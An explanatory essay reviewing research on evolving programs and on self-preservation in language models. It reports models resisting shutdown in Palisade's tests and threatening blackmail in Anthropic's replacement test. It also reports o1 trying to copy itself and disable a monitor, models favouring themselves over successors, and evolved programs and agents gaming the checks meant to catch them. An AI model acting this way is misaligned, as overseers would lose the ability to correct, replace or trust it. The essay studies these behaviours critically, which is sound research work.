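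Müller and his colleagues also object that many people influence which systems spread. A company may select for obedience, while website owners who use its systems may select for holding people's attention and criminals for attacking computers. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had countless breeders with different aims, and that such variety makes it less likely that all systems will become selfish in the same way. He compares systems that people select for engagement to cigarettes, which companies made more addictive to sell more. The harm can be serious, but it comes from the companies' aims rather than from any aim of the product.

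Customers also reward persistence at long tasks, which may be a more likely route to self-preservation unless developers train systems to stop when told. The comparison with domestication is useful here because it draws attention to which behavior is actually rewarded, though it does not show whether developers will get the behavior they intended.

### Programs that evolve inside a computer

Blind selection has already occurred among computer programs. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray started a simulation called Tierra with a single program, 80 instructions long, that copied itself into free computer memory. Copying errors and random changes produced variants. When memory filled up, the simulation deleted mainly the oldest programs and those that made many errors. Ray had set no task, so a program could succeed only by leaving copies.

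Parasitic programs only 45 instructions long soon appeared. They had lost their copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. Some of the longer programs then became resistant, and others evolved ways to use the parasites' processing time to copy themselves. Nobody had designed any of this. None of the programs had a mind, so their exploitation of each other was selfish only in the biologist's sense.

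Avida, a similar system that Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began developing in 1993, lets researchers reward programs with extra processing time. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Ofria and others rewarded programs for performing logical operations. The most complex operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they also rewarded simpler ones, but in none of 50 when they rewarded it alone. The programs still copied themselves, but the researchers' choice of rewards influenced which left the most copies.

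Ofria later described an experiment in which he tried to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He paused the simulation after each mutation, tested the new variant in a separate environment, and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then the programs started getting faster again. The test environment gave them different inputs from the main one, and they had evolved to stop copying when they received the test inputs. When Ofria made the inputs match, some programs evolved to use their speed only part of the time, which gave them a chance of passing the test.

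This result bears on Hendrycks's suggestion that AI systems might hide selfish traits from the people selecting them. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide such traits only if it was already selfish, so the suggestion assumes what it should explain. Their reply holds if hiding requires a motive, but Ofria's programs had no motives, and those that happened to perform badly in the test survived. Selection can therefore produce something that works like deception in entities that began without it. Boudry and Friederich also say that designers would probably notice such a trend and select against it. Ofria did notice, and the programs evolved a way around his first correction. Unlike commercial AI systems, though, they copied themselves between tests, so he controlled only part of their reproduction.

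### Evolving populations of AI agents

Researchers now use selection to improve AI systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps an archive of programs that use a language model to write code. It selects one, has it modify its own code, and tests the new version on programming problems. Versions that still work join the archive and can become parents. In experiments, the share of real software faults that the best program in the archive could repair rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

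Boudry reports that Müller and his colleagues see this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry himself regards it as breeding, because people chose the tests that determine which programs have descendants. He seems right that people control reproduction, but they did not always get the result they intended. Zhang and her colleagues also asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version scored well by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect these claims.

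Selection among AI agents can also favour cooperation. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of 12 agents play a game in which each could give some of its resources to another, who received twice the amount given. Agents had information about how others had behaved earlier, so they could withhold help from those who gave little. The half with the most resources survived to the next generation, and new agents could learn from their strategies. Agents running on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over ten generations, but those running on OpenAI's GPT-4o did not. The survival rule was the same for both, so competition for resources alone did not determine whether selfish behaviour spread.

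### Replication without human supervision

Boudry and Friederich accept that their reassurance would no longer apply if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power. They compare such systems to domestic animals that go feral. If the copies varied and passed on their differences, blind selection could favour those that resisted deletion, and the result might be as dangerous as Hendrycks fears. A very intelligent system might instead plan its own changes, which Boudry and Friederich would not call blind selection, though they do not claim it would be safe.

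Once such systems existed, attempts to remove them could make the survivors harder to remove, as happens with bacteria and antibiotics. Müller and his colleagues emphasise this danger. Boudry agrees about the mechanism but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has continued for decades without catastrophe. But people write nearly all new computer viruses, so that history includes little evolution by the viruses themselves. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, evolving AI could also pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design, instead of waiting for useful mutations.

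*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) begins its response to his doubts about how near this danger is with the precautionary principle, that people should not postpone cost-effective protection against serious harm because the science is uncertain. This is a reason to take precautions, but not evidence that the danger is near. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest measuring whether a particular set of AI agents meets the requirements for evolution, since regulators otherwise couldn't tell when breeding had become an ecosystem.

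Researchers have tested some of the abilities an AI system would need to replicate on its own. In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two language models, given suitable tools, made working copies of themselves in five and nine out of ten trials. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of separate skills, including obtaining computing power and copying a model's files out of a secure system. The best of the five models it tested was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, or on nine of 20 when the institute counted only the hardest versions. The institute concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. In December 2025 it reported that success rates on its simplified tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent. AI systems have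 improved since then, so these results don't establish the limits of the newest ones.

Copying alone would not make such systems evolve. Exact copies of a model have the same abilities, so some would leave more copies than others only because of luck or circumstances, which their descendants do not inherit. But many AI agents keep notes and instructions that they can rewrite. If an agent's notes happened to contain a good way to avoid detection, and the agent passed them on to its copies, those copies would tend to last longer and make more copies of their own.

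## Self-preserving behaviour in language models

Language models did not evolve, but they learn to predict text written by humans, who did. That text often describes people running from danger or bargaining for their lives, and it includes many stories about machines that resist being switched off. Developers then train a model to answer as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant with a name such as Claude, and reward it for completing tasks such as solving mathematics problems or fixing software.

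A model could act as if it feared death without having any of the mechanisms that produce this fear in animals. Since at least 2024, researchers have tested whether models act this way by threatening to shut them down, replace them or let them starve in a simulation.

### Shutting a model down in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, gave models a series of easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The engineer Chin (2026) reports in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that in the first tests, OpenAI's model o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow a shutdown. It still did so in seven of 100 runs when the researchers had told it to allow one.

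Palisade later tested 13 models. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when they were not told to comply. When the user told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent when it was told to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task, and 2 per cent when it was told that this instruction took priority over every other. Chin gives about 90 per cent for Grok 4 under the strongest wording. Palisade varied both the wording of the instruction and where it appeared, which may explain the difference.

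The high rates without an instruction are not very surprising. The models had a task, and nobody had said that stopping mattered more. An office worker might also override a timer that was about to cut the power before she finished a report. Grok 4's 72 per cent is harder to explain this way, because the user had told it to comply.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran a similar test on the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem, so trying to hand in its answers early counted as a failure. It complied in 7 per cent of runs with no advance instruction, and in 84 per cent when they had warned it of a possible shutdown and told it to allow one. When they explained that shutdown took priority over the problems, and how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time when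 they added that they would wipe the machine and replace the model with a newer one. The same instructions removed all resistance from o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate in that exact situation is probably below 0.3 per cent. The rate could be much higher in a slightly different situation, and Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well when the DeepMind researchers tried them. Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single task in which resistance did no serious harm, and that most of the resistance to clear instructions came from one of the 13 models. The results are good evidence that some models will prevent a shutdown to finish a task, but they do little to show that models would do so when much more was at stake.

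### Threatening a model with replacement

In June 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published tests in which the models could do more harm. They gave each of 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In the best-known version, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Chin reports that several models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs.

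The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the models to achieve their goals, and said they had seen no such behaviour in real use. The rates therefore do not measure how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. Telling the models not to blackmail people made them do it less often but did not eliminate it.

Some models explained their threats in terms of their assigned goal. One, whose goal was to serve American interests, wrote that it could no longer do so after its shutdown and therefore had to prevent it. The chess robot that protects itself to win games follows the same reasoning. But Lynch and colleagues also tried a version with no assigned goal, in which the model read in emails that its replacement would share its aims and do the job better. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some questioned the description of the replacement, and some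 simply asserted that self-preservation was critical.

### Letting agents run out of energy

In 1996 Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell described Sugarscape, a simulation in which simple agents search a grid for food. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) put language models in control of the agents in a similar world. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays still, and gains 50 when it finds food. Agents can also reproduce, give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. An agent that runs out of energy dies. The prompt explained these rules but gave the agents no goal.

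In one experiment, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Their figures imply six trials for each of eight models. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in five of the six trials, and those running on Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in three. Agents running on the other five models never attacked, and those running on Claude 3.5 Haiku shared their energy in five trials.

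When the prompt included an extra sentence describing the agent as a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o attacked in only one trial and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in three. Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's change as a sign of a genuine survival instinct, since it attacked less when it had reason to think nothing was at stake. But if the extra sentence made no difference, a change at least that large would still occur about 8 per cent of the time. The original prompt also stated that agents could "attack and kill" others and would die without energy, so it already read like the beginning of a survival story, and the extra sentence may only have suggested a different story.

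In another experiment, the prompt told agents to collect treasure to the north. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models did this every time. When the agents had to cross poison that the prompt said would soon kill them, four models, including GPT-4o, went ahead in only two of six trials. Three others always went ahead.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that agents put survival before the task. However, even the agents that always entered the poison got only about half as far as they did on the safe path, presumably because it killed them. Entering the poison wouldn't help an agent complete its task if it expected to die before reaching the treasure, so its refusal doesn't show that it valued survival more than the task.

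### Four explanations

At least four explanations could account for these results, and none of them requires an ultimate desire to go on existing.

| Explanation | How it produces the behaviour | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | The model continues a situation as people, or AI characters in stories, usually do | The behaviour can occur without a task, and changes when developers change the training text |
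| Role-play that the scenario cues | The model treats the prompt as a drama or a puzzle and plays the expected part | Small changes to the framing or the character's name have large effects |
| Instrumental reasoning about the task | The model works out that it can't finish if it stops | Resistance ends when the task is done, when a trusted successor takes over, or when stopping becomes part of the instructions |
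| Training that rewards finishing | Rewards for completed tasks strengthen a habit of getting round obstacles | Resistance occurs mainly during tasks, and the model treats a shutdown much like a missing file |

Masumori and Ikegami think imitation is the more likely explanation for self-preserving behaviour, because people's writing about decisions often describes ways to survive. Palisade suggested that rewarding models for correct answers in mathematics and programming may teach them to work around obstacles, including some of their instructions.

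The explanations can also work together. A model may have learned from stories that a threatened machine fights back, recognise such a story in the emails, and then reason about how to keep pursuing its assigned goal. One experiment is therefore unlikely to show that a single explanation is correct, but its result may make some of them less likely.

### When the task is over or someone else can finish it

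Rajamanoharan and Nanda also removed the conflict between the task and the shutdown by telling the model to shut down only after it had handed in its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of their runs. We would expect this if models resist shutdown in order to finish the task, whether through reasoning or habit. A strong, general desire to survive would still have been present after the last problem and would probably have caused some resistance. The results don't rule out a weak desire to survive, which the instruction to shut down could have outweighed.

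Obeying a clear instruction to stop does not rule out instrumental reasoning, since a model whose goal is to do what the user most wants would stop when told to, just as a waiter would stop fetching soup if the customer cancelled it. But the results make it unlikely that these models value running more than obeying a clear instruction.

How strongly a model is told to pursue its goal also matters. In tests of OpenAI's o1 by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI systems, researchers told the model to pursue its goal strongly and let it find messages about its replacement. Chin reports that it tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of runs. In another test, it tried to disable a monitoring system in about 5 per cent of runs with the strong instruction and less than 1 per cent without it. This fits the view that models protect themselves to achieve a goal, though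 the instruction could also prompt the model to play a dramatic role.

Other results are harder to explain by the task alone. Chin reports that Palisade found more resistance when it told models they would never run again. A permanent shutdown interrupts a set of mathematics problems no more than a temporary one, unless the model expects to resume the set later. Models had even less task-related reason to resist in the Anthropic test where they had no assigned goal and their successor shared their aims. Those that distrusted the successor may still have been reasoning about the company's interests, but those that just declared self-preservation critical look more like characters in a story.

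Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how models judge their own replacement. They asked 23 models whether a company should upgrade from one AI system to another that scored slightly better. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as the proposed successor, with the same scores both times. If the successor scores 2 points higher, it can be reasonable to recommend switching or to decide that the gain doesn't justify the disruption, but a model's answer should not depend on which role it was given. The researchers counted how often a model rejected the upgrade when answering as the old system but recommended it when answering as the new one.

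The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40 per cent. Models extremely rarely showed the opposite inconsistency, arguing against themselves both times, so random answers do not explain the results. Models playing the old system often invented drawbacks of switching that they dismissed when playing the new one.

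Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge as outsiders. The answers they gave as outsiders mostly agreed with those they gave as the proposed successor. In the most biased models, they agreed weakly or not at all with the answers given as the system in use. The researchers conclude that the bias comes mainly from resistance to replacement. But the successor always had the better average score, so a model that argued for whichever side it was on would distort the evidence more when it played the old system. The same pattern could therefore appear in a model that had no resistance to being replaced.

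When the researchers described the successor as a fine-tuned version of the old system, the rate fell from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent in one version of the model Qwen3, and from 33.2 to 16.7 per cent in another that reasons at length before answering. Instrumental reasoning would produce some fall, because a modified version of a system is more likely than an unrelated one to share its goals. A mind that cared about its lineage would also object less. But a company's technical staff might also prefer such an upgrade, since it would probably disrupt their work less.

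An instruction to accept replacement reduced the rates further, to 32.1 per cent in the first version and 3.2 per cent in the second. Migliarini and colleagues consider the first version's remaining rate evidence of a robust drive that competes with instructions. The second version's result makes me doubt this. That version has the same base model but reasons for longer, so the first may have failed to work out what the instruction implied. However, reasoning models sometimes recognise a test, and may answer as they think the researchers want.

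### Whether models treat the threat as a story

Much of the resistance in this test may have come from a misunderstanding about whether the user wanted Gemini 2.5 Pro to find a way round the shutdown. The DeepMind researchers looked at runs in which the model failed to comply, and found that in 33 per cent of them its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. When the model had been told in advance to allow the shutdown, it failed less often, but the figure among those failures was 89 per cent.

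Role-play, in the sense of knowingly pretending, explains the blackmail less well. Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its written reasoning treated the situation as real. We might have expected the opposite if Claude had been playing along with an obvious fiction. But a model can also continue a story without recognising it as one, and it may behave better when it suspects a test, so the comparison does not rule out any of the four explanations.

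*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer effect of character. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, and did so considerably less often when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. Instrumental reasoning does not predict this difference, because the sabotage would have served the goal equally well under any name. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, think that a different name detaches the model from the character they trained, and that it falls back on how AI systems behave in the text it learned from.

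### Changing what models read

We can test the role of text more directly by training models on different collections of it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with stories about malevolent machines and most discussions of AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

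The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between two actions. In one situation, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The questions also covered deception, flattery and the pursuit of power, so the results concern bad behaviour in general, not just self-preservation.

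| Training text | Bad choices on questions that the invented documents covered | Bad choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that the text about AI in a model's training data affects how it answers as an assistant. The differences persisted after the researchers gave all four models the same further training as assistants. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AI then chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary-text model after this further training, so bad examples do not always have lasting bad effects.

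However, choosing at random would give 50 per cent, and the models only picked answers, without carrying out a task. Removing text about AI also left in everything people have written about their own wish to live. The experiment is therefore a much better test of whether models imitate AI characters than of whether they imitate human fear of death. To test whether they imitate that fear, someone would have to train a model on text in which nobody tried to survive, and this would leave so little human writing that the model might not learn to do anything useful.

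Kutasov and colleagues found a similar result with the blackmail test. They trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories in which AI characters behaved admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which it advised people on their own ethical dilemmas. This reduced the average rate across blackmail and two other kinds of misconduct from 22 to about 1 per cent.

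Researchers have concluded that Claude relied on patterns from text it was trained on earlier, because its training as an assistant consisted mostly of conversations and had not taught it how to behave when acting on its own. The evidence supports this, but instrumental reasoning could still have been involved. A model that has learned to care about honesty has more reason not to blackmail someone, just as the chess robot would if it also cared about people.

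Kutasov and colleagues also argue that rewards did not cause the misconduct, because it kept falling while they trained models with rewards. But those rewards came from situations meant to teach harmlessness. The result is weak evidence about rewards for finishing long tasks, so Palisade's suggestion remains plausible.

### Results for newer models

Claude models' blackmail rates on the original test have fallen sharply. According to the Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says its models have not blackmailed anyone in testing since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. Kutasov and colleagues report a rate of zero for Claude Opus 4.5, released the following month, and say that Anthropic has used the new methods on every model since. Chin reports that more recent Claude models score at or near zero.

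Some of this improvement is less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations very like the test. Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic released in 2026. Newer models' training data may also have included descriptions of the test, since Anthropic published it before training them. The results of Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models in unfamiliar situations are therefore stronger evidence of a real change than the zero blackmail rate.

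The fall is not a general trend across companies. In the upgrade test by Migliarini and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 favoured itself in 61.3 per cent of cases, up from 20.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.1. All 23 models in that test and all the models in Palisade's experiments with mathematics problems date from 2025 or earlier, so we can't infer from those figures how often the models of late 2026 resist.

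A low rate can also come from too much deference. When Migliarini and colleagues used real products and their published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any competitor, including some with lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89 per cent of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent, although Claude's published scores were better. These preferences might reflect loyalty to a product line, or just what the models' training data contained about the products.

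### What models write about their own ending

Developers train models in how to talk about themselves, so if a model responds calmly when asked whether it minds being switched off, that may show only that the training worked. Kutasov and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 4.5 gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

Mao collected 600 texts about endings from six models, including three versions of Claude, and scored the language for features such as a lack of concern for the future. The models could write as if they accepted their own end, and further training on 500 invented examples made one of them do so more strongly. Because Mao prompted the models to write this way, the texts are evidence only of what they can write, not of what they want.

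Mao distinguishes a system that is indifferent to its own ending from one that has learned to appear indifferent but still prefers to continue. Both could write the same farewell, and they would act differently only if the second had a chance to act on its preference. Tests of behaviour are therefore more informative than interviews, provided the model doesn't recognise the test.

### Behaviour and motive

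In some tests, language models act to keep themselves in operation. How often they do so ranges from never to nearly always, depending on the model, its training and a few words of instruction. Fear in animals also varies with circumstances, but a mouse can't be instructed not to flee a cat.

The results of the shutdown tests best fit a tendency to finish tasks, while characters and stories from the training text seem to play a larger part in the blackmail tests. Neither kind of test has isolated a desire to survive for its own sake. To look for one, researchers could let a model finish its work, credibly assure it that a successor will do any future work equally well, and then give it an easy way to keep running without telling it whether to do so. A preference too weak to overcome a clear instruction might still appear without one. Researchers would have to repeat the test with different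 names and settings, in case the model was following a familiar story.
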